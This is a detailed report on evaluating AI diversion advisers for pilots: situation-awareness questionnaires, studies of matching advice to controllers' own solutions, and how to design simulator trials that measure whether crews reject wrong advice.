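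Taylor and colleagues also cite a US Air Force simulator study in which the SART score was more sensitive than questions that tested memory. However, the online guide reports that Jones concluded in 2000 that the evidence for SART's validity was "weak at best". It also reports an air traffic control simulation by Endsley and colleagues in which SART scores did not respond to a change of display. This matters because a company would use such ratings mainly to compare displays.

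CC-SART uses the same format as SART, and less evidence supports it. The qualities being rated are also more abstract than SART's, and a pilot may not know what it means to rate the "association" of a diversion page. Taylor provided computerised examples from everyday life for each scale, which should help, but they add training time to a method whose main advantage is speed.

### Asking pilots for facts with SAGAT

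Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, SAGAT, avoids self-judgement. The experimenter freezes the simulator and covers the displays, as in a prediction test, but asks about the flight instead of the system's behaviour. The questions cover the three parts of situation awareness, which Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, describe as the basis of the technique. For the Arden diversion, they might be:

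- What is the crosswind at Arden, and how old is the report?
- How much can the crosswind rise before it exceeds the aircraft's limit?
- If you can't land at Arden, will you reach Brook with your final reserve intact?

Pilots who had used either display would probably answer "6 knots" to the opening question. The experimenter must check this against the simulated wind, 27 knots, and mark it wrong. An experimenter who checked it against the adviser's page instead would mark it right and miss the error that the questionnaire also failed to detect.

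SAGAT also has weaknesses. It covers only the facts the experimenter thought to ask about, and, as with prediction tests, the questions themselves can raise awareness. Because the displays are hidden, a pilot who answers wrongly may have seen the figure and forgotten it. An FAA study of air traffic control instructors compared SAGAT and SART with SPAM, another query method, which has no memory component.

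SAGAT cannot completely replace CC-SART either. If two pilots both know the crosswind, but one read it at a glance and the other had to search three pages, CC-SART could pick up the difference. The most worrying result would be that a pilot rates understandability highly but gets the facts wrong, which a company can find only by using both methods.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) points out that there is no standard choice of measure, even for situation awareness alone. For new US Army pilot aids, *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making and Situation Awareness* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends several complementary measures and realistic scenarios that include unusual, difficult cases.

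### CC-SART and AI advisers

No published study since 2020 appears to have used CC-SART to rate an AI adviser. The questionnaire was not prominent before then either. Jeannot and colleagues reviewed nine measures for European air traffic control in 2003, including SAGAT and SART but not CC-SART.

A company could still use the ten-scale version to compare early drafts of a display, but would have to adapt it. In the development paper, nearly every quality describes "the situation", so a pilot who calls the situation confusing could mean the storm, the recommendation or the page it appears on. Taylor's team suspected that the people in its automation experiment had trouble separating the demands of the task from those of the automation. Pilots should therefore rate the page and the recommendation separately, after flying the same diversion with each display.

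At least one of those diversions should contain wrong advice, to show whether the ratings fall when they should.

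## Matching the system's advice to the way people solve the problem

An advisory system with a clear, familiar display may still solve the problem differently from its user. One captain diverts to the airport where the aircraft will land with the most fuel, while another accepts less fuel for a longer runway. A system that ranks airports by a fixed formula will match one captain's choices more often than the other's.

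*Strategic conformance* is the match between the solution a system proposes and the way the human would solve the same problem. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, distinguishes the solution from the reasoning behind it. Suppose a captain wants to divert to Arden for its fuel, and the system recommends Arden for its maintenance contract. Westin expects people to assume that a system that proposes their solution has reached it for their reasons. The captain would be wrong to assume this, and might not find out until a later diversion, when the contract favoured a different airport.

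The main experiments come from air traffic control and concern *conflicts*, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close, usually within five nautical miles. A controller can turn either aircraft or change its speed or altitude, so most conflicts have several safe solutions.

### Measuring the match

Researchers start by recording how a person solves the same problem several times without help. People who recognised the problem might just repeat their last answer. In *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, Borst, Westin and Hilburn therefore rotated the whole traffic picture and renamed the points where aircraft leave the sector, without changing the geometry of the conflict.

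The next step is to describe each solution by its features. Westin uses five, from the broadest to the most detailed:

1. the overall approach, such as whether the aircraft that the controller instructs first passes behind the other or in front of it
2. which aircraft the controller instructs
3. the type of manoeuvre (heading, speed or both)
4. its direction
5. its size, such as the number of degrees

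In a hypothetical example, aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B is flying west towards the same point. A controller meets this conflict four times, turning A right three times and B left once. The table scores two proposals on three features: aircraft, type and direction.

| Proposal | Match with "turn A right" (three times) | Match with "turn B left" (once) | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
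| Turn A right | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 83% |
| Slow B down | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 8% |

Comparing the controller's four solutions with one another in the same way gives six pairs. Three pairs match on every feature and three match only on the type of manoeuvre, so the average match is 67%. No single proposal could score above 83% with this controller, so a designer who required a 95% match would be asking for more consistency than the controller has.

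The choice of features affects the result. Turning A right takes it behind B, and turning B left takes it behind A. If the only feature is whether the first aircraft to turn passes behind the other, all four solutions count as identical.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The MUFASA project tested whether people accept advice more readily when it matches their own solution. Its 16 participants came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, and three were still finishing their training. They first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. Two weeks later they handled the same conflicts, disguised by rotation, with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each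 one, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

Controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. One chapter of Westin's thesis gives a matching acceptance rate of 76.2%, but another gives 75.0%, which would mean 64 rejections. On either figure, controllers accepted their own solutions significantly more often than their colleagues' (56.6%). They also responded faster to their own solutions, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'.

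Busy traffic raised acceptance by almost the same amount as matching the advice to the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in complex scenarios and 57.0% in simple ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure, controllers may not have fully evaluated the advice. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that people agree with the advice or that they are too busy to examine it.

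The researchers had also told the controllers that every recommendation would resolve the conflict, so controllers who rejected one were choosing between solutions they had reason to think would work. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer sound advice that resembles their own solutions, but it could not show whether they would notice if advice that resembled their own solutions was unsound.

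### The search for reasons

In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to try to explain the rejections. They considered whether controllers solved conflicts inconsistently, distrusted automation as a source of advice, or failed to understand the display.

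To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller solve one right-angle conflict four times, and described each solution in four ways. Ten of the 14 controllers were consistent in all four solutions on at least one description, and all 14 were consistent in at least three. The second result is weaker than it sounds, partly because one description had only two possible values, passing behind or passing in front. On that description, 11 controllers chose the same value at least three times, but someone tossing a coin before each conflict would do so with a probability of 10 in 16. Using four descriptions also makes it more likely that a person will look consistent on at least one.

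Westin's later analysis of five conflicts found that controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to pass behind or in front, but not in the direction or size of a turn. An exact replay of a controller's earlier turn could therefore differ from what the same controller would do two weeks later. This probably explains some of the MUFASA rejections, but it can't be the whole explanation. Controllers also disagreed with one another, yet they accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, so a difference from their own choice was often not enough to make them reject advice.

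The test of distrust was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from a colleague or from automation and accepted 19 of 20 recommendations. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

The nine trainees tested two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds were safe. They found one version easier to understand, but the version made no difference to how often they accepted the system's advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 recommendations that matched their own solutions (78%) and 12 of the 18 that did not (67%), a difference that was not significant.

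*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) also reports no significant effect of conformance in nine trainees. Both papers appear to describe the same nine people, so they should not count as separate failures to repeat the MUFASA result. The sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in MUFASA.

### Personal, group and optimised advice in MAHALO

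The MAHALO project's 2022 experiments were larger and varied both the match and the amount of information. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later they received three kinds of advice on two of those conflicts:

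- Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

Each kind of advice appeared as the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe options, or the heading, the diagram and a sentence that included the target separation. The controllers rated how much they agreed with each recommendation.

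| Site and conflict | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, over both personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, over optimised |

Personal advice was therefore clearly better than optimised advice in only one case out of four, and worse in another. One reason may be that the personal models were poor. The researchers had too little data to train them by machine learning, so they derived each model from patterns in six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had varied their solutions.

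The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, aiming to keep aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues found that controllers tended to respond better to optimised advice when it kept aircraft about as far apart as they normally did. The researchers compared controllers with closer and more distant preferences on seven measures, at three levels of information, for each of the four cases in the table, making 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the 11 went the opposite way. Separation is a plausible preference to match, but these results need repeating.

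More information did not significantly raise acceptance overall, and acceptance tended to be slightly lower with it. The researchers suggest that controllers who can see the intended separation can also see that it differs from the one they want. If so, the information was useful, because a display should help people reject advice they have good reason to reject, even if that lowers the acceptance rate.

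The project's guidelines go further than these results justify. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli et al., 2023) states that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and reduces the need for transparency, because a system that is doing the right thing doesn't have to explain itself. But the user has to know that the system is doing the right thing, and advice that matches the user's own choice shows only that the two agree.

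### Learning one person's strategy from data

A system that matches its advice to individuals has to learn what each of them would do. For a master's thesis at Delft, *Personalized Automation for Air Traffic Control using Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Rooijen (2019) trained neural networks to do this for 12 people, none of them professional controllers. Each person controlled simulated traffic for 80 minutes and gave about 230 commands. For every command, the software saved an image of the safe and unsafe headings and speeds at that moment. The networks learned to predict the command's type, direction and approximate size from the image. Van Rooijen trained the personal models on each person's first three runs and tested them on the fourth.

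On average, the personal models predicted individual parts of a command correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for general models trained on everyone's commands. The difference was statistically significant but small. Van Rooijen calculated that the chance of predicting all three parts of a heading command correctly ranged from 22% to 58%, depending on the person.

People who were more consistent were easier to predict. Van Rooijen measured consistency in the type and direction of commands by the share of the more common option:

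Consistency = commands of the more common kind ÷ all commands

Someone who turns aircraft left 80 times and right 20 times scores 0.8, and someone with no preference scores 0.5. A combined measure that also covered command size correlated at 0.75 with the personal models' performance. For two participants, the personal model did no better than the general one, possibly because those participants changed strategy in the last run.

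A diversion adviser would have much less to learn from. An airline pilot is unlikely to make 230 diversions in a career, so most of the examples would have to come from a simulator, where the pilot might choose differently. The model would also learn from the pilot's bad choices unless someone found and removed them.

### How far the results apply to pilots

The participants in all these experiments were controllers, trainees or students, but some older work involved pilots. For *Display Techniques for Pilot Interactions with Intelligent Avionics*, Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre (1987) interviewed three US Air Force pilots about how they would think through a strike mission, and built trial displays from the answers. They wanted the displays to follow the pilot's preferred way of reasoning and guard against the errors it tends to produce. The pilots rated the displays, but the study did not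 test whether they accepted advice more readily when it matched their own reasoning.

The MUFASA result may not carry over unchanged. Matching advice to individuals is worthwhile only if they disagree with one another. In Zhang and colleagues' diversion experiment, the pilots largely agreed except when Hamburg closed, and in that case some of them had overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Advice matched to those pilots would have confirmed their mistake.

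### The case for and against conforming advice

The best argument for conformance is that people get no benefit from a system they refuse to use. Westin attributes the failure of several earlier air traffic control tools partly to controllers' reluctance to accept them. Many conflicts also have no single best solution. If turning aircraft A and turning aircraft B are equally safe, there is little reason to recommend the one the controller likes less. A familiar solution also takes less effort to check.

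The argument is much weaker when one solution is safer than the other. Westin and colleagues concede that a conforming system will sometimes reproduce human errors. In the constructed diversion example, suppose a captain always prefers the airport where the aircraft would arrive with the most fuel. An adviser that had learned this habit would recommend Arden, even though the current weather report leads the original adviser to put Brook first. The captain would be more likely to accept the conforming advice, and so to divert to the less safe airport.

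An adviser that copies the captain also can't offer a second opinion. Suppose a captain would choose an unsuitable airport in 4 of 100 diversions, and an adviser is wrong equally often but its errors are unrelated to the captain's. The adviser will be right in 96% of the cases where the captain is wrong, and its disagreement gives the captain a reason to look again. A perfect copy would agree with the captain every time, including when the captain is wrong. In practice, their errors are not fully independent, since both may rely on the same old weather report, but training the adviser to imitate the captain removes whatever independence there was.

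Westin also warns that conformance can raise trust regardless of the system's actual performance, and regards this as an ethical problem. Pilots who have seen an adviser agree with them 50 times may conclude that it is accurate, but if it was copying them, their agreement shows only that the copying works.

For this reason, one proposal from the 2015 follow-up seems unwise for a cockpit. Westin and colleagues suggest that a new system could begin by conforming closely to its user, then gradually move towards better solutions once the user trusts it. But the pilot would have come to trust the system while it was agreeing with them, and would then apply that trust to a different kind of advice. The change would also undermine the pilot's mental model, because the system would no longer behave as the pilot had learned to expect.

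### Explaining a disagreement

Cocchioni and colleagues, who support conformance, respond to the charge of copying by saying that the system should mainly look for the best solution rather than mimic the user. It should take account of the user's preferences where it can, and explain why its solution is better when it goes against them. The user would then still get a second opinion.

The design is sensible, but MAHALO did not test it, because the added sentence did not compare the system's solution with the controller's own. Westin and colleagues list that comparison as a next step for research.

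To explain a disagreement, the system needs the user's own choice for comparison. It could predict that choice from a personal model, but judging by van Rooijen's figures, the prediction would often be wrong. Asking the user is more reliable, and some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment proposed that the system wait until they had picked an airport. If the captain picks Arden, the page could then show "Brook: 400 kg less fuel on arrival, crosswind 9 knots instead of 27". The captain can check both differences, and the system needs no record of the captain's habits.

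Cocchioni and colleagues recommend the opposite order, giving advice before the user decides. That may suit a controller who has seconds to respond and would otherwise have to abandon a finished plan. A crew with several minutes can choose first, so the advice doesn't influence its choice.

### Whether to match the individual, the group or the procedure

According to Westin, matching advice to an individual requires that the person be consistent over time and that people differ from one another. For a cockpit adviser, it also seems necessary that all the options be acceptably safe. A preferred margin above a fixed minimum meets this condition. MAHALO's guidelines suggest personalising separation distance, and the equivalent for a diversion might be extra fuel above the final reserve. The pilot can set such a margin directly, so the system doesn't have to infer it.

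Matching advice to the group's usual solution is harder to justify as a way of winning acceptance. Cocchioni and colleagues saw no added benefit from it, and in MAHALO it did well in one case and badly in two. If half of the controllers would turn aircraft A and half would turn aircraft B, a group model will recommend a solution that half of them would not have chosen. Group data are more useful for drawing up a list of options. The European project CORA planned to give controllers an ordered list of solutions to choose from, based on the answers of earlier groups.

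Where a standard procedure exists, the system should follow it, even if a particular pilot would do something else. FOCUS already does this when it compares a startled pilot's gaze with the emergency procedure. Westin thinks uniformity may be better than personalisation in some settings, including the flight deck, and sees a similar need for it wherever people work in teams. An airliner's two pilots have to anticipate each other's actions, and a system tuned to the captain could be unpredictable to the first officer.

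Harmless settings also become more complicated when two pilots share a cockpit. If the captain asks for an extra 500 kg of fuel on arrival, the system may remove some airports from the list. The page should show both pilots the setting and the airports it has removed, so that the first officer can question the captain's choice.

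## Testing in a simulator whether pilots accept good advice and reject bad advice

A safety case that relies on pilots to catch wrong advice needs an estimate of how often they catch it. Questionnaires and comparisons of mental models can suggest why pilots might miss an error, but a company has to measure how often they miss one by testing them in a simulator with an adviser that is sometimes wrong.

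### Setting up the trial

Take the diversion adviser that recommends Arden because of an old weather report. The company wants to know whether showing the report's age, and the crosswind at which Arden loses first place, helps crews to reject Arden. It needs to test at least three versions of the flight deck:

- no adviser, only the charts, weather and fuel information that crews already have
- the adviser's ranking without an explanation
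- the adviser's ranking with the explanation

The difference in results between the two adviser versions measures the effect of the explanation. A group of crews without an adviser shows whether pilots would have chosen better alone, as they may well do when the advice is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested a decision aid for drone missions without such a group, so, as they acknowledge, they could not compare aided with unaided performance.

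The pilots should resemble the people who will use the adviser. They should include both captains and first officers, and fly in pairs if airlines will use it that way. Each pair makes one decision, so 24 pilots flying in pairs provide only 12 tests. The pilots should receive the training that the airline plans to give, because an extra warning from the experimenters could make them more careful than they would be in service.

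The pilots also need a realistic workload during the test. A pilot whose only task is to study a ranking can check every figure in it. During a real diversion, the crew also flies the aircraft, talks to air traffic control, works through a checklist and informs the cabin.

Wrong advice is the hardest part of the test to design well. Experienced pilots who haven't seen the adviser's recommendations should agree beforehand which airports are acceptable in each scenario. The crew must be able to discover the error from information in the cockpit or over the radio, because otherwise they could only reject the advice by luck. Roth and colleagues advise evaluators to consider the known limits of both the technology and the person at each step of the design. The adviser's hazard analysis should already list the technology's limits.

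Researchers should plant at least one error that pilots can see in the explanation, such as the old weather report, and at least one that the explanation doesn't show, such as heavy traffic at the recommended airport. An explanation could help pilots notice the old weather report while drawing their attention away from the traffic, so a trial with only the weather error would overstate how well the display works.

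The adviser's error rate also affects the result. Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants a 65% reliable aid and others a 90% reliable one. With the fuller of two explanations, participants rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. A certified adviser might be wrong once in thousands of uses, so a trial with an error on every third flight will probably overestimate how alert pilots will be.

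A series of sound recommendations followed by one wrong one better imitates real operations. Once a crew has caught an error, or learned that it missed one, it will treat later advice differently. For the same reason, a different group of crews should test each version of the adviser on the planted error. The drawback is that each crew provides only one useful observation of the most important event, its response to wrong advice.

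### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations | It is perfect if pilots accept everything |
| Correct rejection | Wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations | It is perfect if pilots reject everything |
| Decision time | Seconds from recommendation to choice, separately for right and wrong advice | A quick decision can mean a clear display or no check |
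| Situation awareness | SAGAT questions, on separate flights | The questions can prompt pilots to look |
| Workload | Ratings, together with performance on the crew's other tasks | Ratings can stay the same while other tasks suffer |
| Trust | A questionnaire, reported apart from the rest | Pilots may not act on the trust they report |

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration.

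A crew can reject bad advice for a bad reason, such as the captain disliking Arden's restaurants, so the experimenters should record why each crew decided as it did. Gegoff and colleagues built this into their scoring by asking participants both to choose a plan and to judge whether the aid's information was accurate. An acceptance counted as correct only if both answers were right. However, they measured decision time using only correct decisions. A company that did the same would leave quick acceptances of wrong advice out of its timing data, and those are the cases it most needs to know about.

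### Two displays and 100 recommendations

Suppose a company tests two displays, A and B, each with 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Agreement with the adviser | 84% | 92% |
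| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.80 |

Display B scores higher on agreement, but pilots make the same number of correct decisions with both displays, because with B they accept four more pieces of right advice and four more pieces of wrong advice. With either display, they do no better than a pilot who accepts everything without looking, who would also make 80 correct decisions.

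The last row measures how well pilots tell right advice from wrong, regardless of how willing they are to accept advice in general. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 90% gives about 1.28. For display A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. For display B, it is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. A pilot who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score 0. With display B, pilots therefore accept more advice, both right and wrong, and are worse at telling right advice from wrong.

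How much that matters in practice depends on what each mistake leads to. A crew that rejects correct advice may lose a few minutes comparing airports itself, while a crew that accepts wrong advice may fly to an airport where it can't land. If an adviser gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses and these acceptance rates held, crews would accept it once in about 16,700 uses with display A and once in 12,500 with display B.

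The company should still report the two acceptance rates beside d′, because very different pairs of rates can produce the same value. d′ cannot be calculated when pilots accept all or none of either kind of advice, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually add a small correction to the counts, but with few observations d′ depends partly on that correction.

Twenty wrong recommendations per display are also too few to choose between A and B. Even if every wrong recommendation went to a different crew, the difference between 12 and 16 acceptances could easily be due to chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30). The company would need about 82 crews for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true acceptance rates were 60% and 80%.

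### When nobody accepts the wrong advice

A small trial can also produce a result that looks perfect. Suppose 12 pilots each face one wrong recommendation, alone, and all 12 reject it. If the true acceptance rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 12 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

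The trial therefore cannot rule out that pilots using the display would accept more than one in five wrong recommendations. If one of the 12 pilots had accepted the wrong recommendation, the upper bound would be about 34%. To bring the bound below 5%, the company would need to test 59 pilots and have none of them accept.

Testing the same 12 pilots five times each would not give 60 independent observations, because a careful pilot tends to be careful every time, and anyone who has caught one error will look for the next. It is more practical to test many crews in a cheaper simulator that reproduces the decision and its time pressure, then test a smaller number in a full flight simulator to check that they behave the same way there.

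### Pilots who checked less

NASA ran a similar trial in 2016, but without any wrong advice. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, recruited 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flight hours. Each pilot played a ground operator who finds diversions for several aircraft at once, a job that does not yet exist. In each of six scenarios, they had to land six aircraft under time pressure. For each aircraft, a planning program assessed the runways within 200 nautical miles and recommended one.

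Each pilot used three versions of the program, with two scenarios per version, in an order that varied between pilots. One version gave the recommended runway with basic facts about it. Another added the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. The fullest version also gave the reasons for that figure. In all three, pilots could look up the airport's weather broadcast and the approach charts that the program had relied on.

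| How often pilots did this | Recommendation only | Probability added, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather broadcast or approach charts | 62–65% | 28–44% |
| Looked at other options for low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other options for high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

Trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons and lowest when they saw only the recommendation. But checking dropped about as much when pilots saw the probability alone as when they saw the reasons, so the reasons had little to do with the drop. The study's summary also reports that pilots agreed with the program more when they had more information, though that difference was not statistically significant in the detailed results (p > 0.10).

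The program always recommended the best option it could find, so the trial can't show whether the pilots were wise to check its recommendations less. Checking less saved time for the aircraft that needed it if the program was reliable, but if it had been using an old weather report, the pilots would have skipped the check that could have exposed the fault.

The pilots kept looking for alternatives when the program reported a high risk, which is encouraging, but this protects them only when the program detects the risk. A program that had Arden's crosswind wrongly recorded as 6 knots would show a high chance of landing there, and figures like that led these pilots to check less.

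### Reported trust and actual use

Two November 2025 reports from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory give reasons for caution about using trust questionnaires in place of planted errors. A company might make this substitution because questionnaires are quick and cheap.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes an experiment in which 17 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. They could switch on automation for any of the tasks, either on their own initiative or in response to a prompt. They filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation beforehand, and another about this automation after each of four five-minute runs.

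Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on (all p > 0.48), but they were more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Without a prompt, they were more likely to hand over the fuel and tracking tasks than the other two tasks. They used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to the aviators. Five minutes may also have been too short to notice the difference.

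Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use. The aviators were deciding whether to hand over a task rather than judging a recommendation, and the researchers did not score whether each decision was right. The study is a good reason to report trust separately from behaviour, but a company can't use it to estimate how many wrong recommendations pilots will accept.

The experiment in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* did include wrong advice and found a similar gap. Participants used an automated aid that was right 87% of the time. Those who received an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who did not. Participants followed the aid 71% of the time when it was wrong, and the explanation did not change that rate, so a company that asked only about trust would have reported an improvement.

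### Workload and awareness in the second Army study

The laboratory's other report, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, appears to show that more information harms pilots. In the study, 24 Army aviators performed a similar set of four tasks with automation that responded to their estimated workload. In half of the runs, an extra panel showed that estimate and the thresholds at which the automation would switch on or off. The automation also took over tasks by itself in half of the runs, and in the other half it only suggested doing so and left the decision to the aviator. Each aviator flew all four combinations of panel setting and automation type.

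Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and lowered situation awareness, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding phases of flight. Their table of averages does not support the conclusion about workload. The aviators scored higher on multitasking efficiency with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64), so they coped better with it. The table prints these scores with a minus sign so that a higher number means more workload, and Vogl and colleagues seem to have read the scale backwards. The aviators' own ratings on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ (p = 0.765).

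In tests of awareness, aviators with the panel did better on questions about what would happen next (averages of 0.72 and 0.54, against 0.21 and 0.36 without it) but worse on questions about what was happening at the time (0.57 and 0.82, against 0.70 and 0.85). The panel also displayed the automation's thresholds, which are much less useful to a pilot than the reason for a particular recommendation. The study is therefore weak evidence against putting explanations on a diversion page.

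Leaving the decision to the pilot had a clearer effect, raising scores for understanding the current situation from 0.57 to 0.82 with the panel and from 0.70 to 0.85 without it. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people probably remember that more easily when they made the choice themselves. Even so, the result favours advisers that leave the decision to the crew.

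Vogl and colleagues also measured how much the aviators looked at tasks the automation was handling, and interpreted less looking as more trust. Aviators looked at the automated fuel task less when they had handed it over voluntarily, which the researchers treat as a benefit. But the automation was only about 80% reliable, and without a count of missed errors, nobody can tell whether the aviators were watching too little. The NASA figures on checking have the same problem.

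### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Reviews of the research are more favourable to explanations than some of the individual experiments are. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. In six of them, participants responded to a system's proposals, as a pilot responds to an adviser's. Three of the six found that transparency helped people both to accept correct proposals and to reject incorrect ones. None of the six found that it made decisions less accurate or increased workload. With more transparency, people responded faster in some experiments and more slowly in others.

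The National Academies cite another review, of 15 studies by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which found that transparency helped to offset the problems people have when automation leaves them out of the loop. The National Academies also describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues with several unmanned vehicles, in which adding the system's reasoning raised correct acceptance of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by about as much. Adding the system's uncertainty then raised correct acceptance by only 2% but correct rejection by 14%, so in that experiment it helped mainly to stop people from accepting bad advice, the mistake that matters most for safety.

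These reviews contain little evidence about airline pilots. Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues found used people who were not experts in the task. Only the NASA study used airline pilots, and it contained no wrong advice, so the review doesn't show whether explanations help airline pilots reject wrong advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results into an average effect because the experiments reported their statistics too differently. In a review without such an average, an experiment with ten people can look as persuasive as one with 176.

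Gegoff and colleagues provide the most detailed counterexample. In their study, 193 participants, mostly students, each chose between two drones in 120 missions. A decision aid recommended one drone but could overlook a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculate its effect. Everyone could see how the aid compared the drones. Half could also see which hazards it had included and how much each had changed the score, so they could find errors by comparing this information with the map.

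| Average result | Basic explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejection, aid 90% reliable | 67% | 65% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (out of 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The fuller explanation helped people accept sound advice more often, faster and with less effort. It did not help them reject wrong advice, although it contained the information they needed to do so. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked at it less closely when the aid was usually right, but they did not track eye movements, so participants may instead have read the information and failed to understand it. The evidence that the aid's reliability changed the explanation's effect on rejections is also weak, because the interaction was not significant (p = 0.12).

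Several differences could explain why this result conflicts with Mercado's. Gegoff's basic explanation already included reasons, which left less room for improvement, though Mercado's participants also improved after they had seen the system's reasoning. The kind of information may matter more, because people can use a statement that the system is uncertain to decide when to look harder, while a full account of the calculation helps only those who have already decided to check it.

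Displaying uncertainty doesn't always help either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments with an aid for avoiding collisions between ships. Participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation had no benefit. A confidence figure can help people reject an error only if it is low when the aid is wrong. The diversion adviser would display high confidence in Arden, because nothing in its data suggests a problem.

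The briefing result is also limited. If an aid is usually right, pilots perform better when they follow it more often, but researchers have to test separately how pilots respond when it is wrong.

Explanations have therefore improved the acceptance of good advice more consistently than the rejection of bad advice. Judging from these experiments, rejection seems most likely to improve if pilots are shown facts that point directly to a likely error and that they can notice without already being suspicious. One example is a mark beside an expired weather report, but none of the experiments tested such a mark with airline crews.

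### Advisers that are usually right

Overreliance becomes harder to prevent as a system improves. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the "automation conundrum," in which a human supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. Checking is tiring, and a person who has found nothing wrong in 200 recommendations has good reason to spend less effort on the next one.

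The same pattern appears when a system does more of the work. In Zhang and colleagues' diversion experiment, the recommendations led pilots to overlook the traffic at Hanover, but caused no such oversight in the two earlier emergencies, where the advice was sound. A trial with only ordinary diversions would not have shown this difference.

A more reliable aid can still be safer even if people accept a larger share of its wrong plans. With the fuller explanation, Gegoff's participants accepted 24% of wrong plans from the 65% reliable aid and 35% from the 90% reliable one. If the aids gave 35 and 10 wrong plans per 100 recommendations, people would accept about eight wrong plans from the first and three or four from the second. But if a company measured the 24% rate with an early, unreliable prototype and used it in the safety case for a 90% reliable finished product, it would predict only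 two or three accepted wrong plans per 100 recommendations and underestimate the risk by nearly a third.

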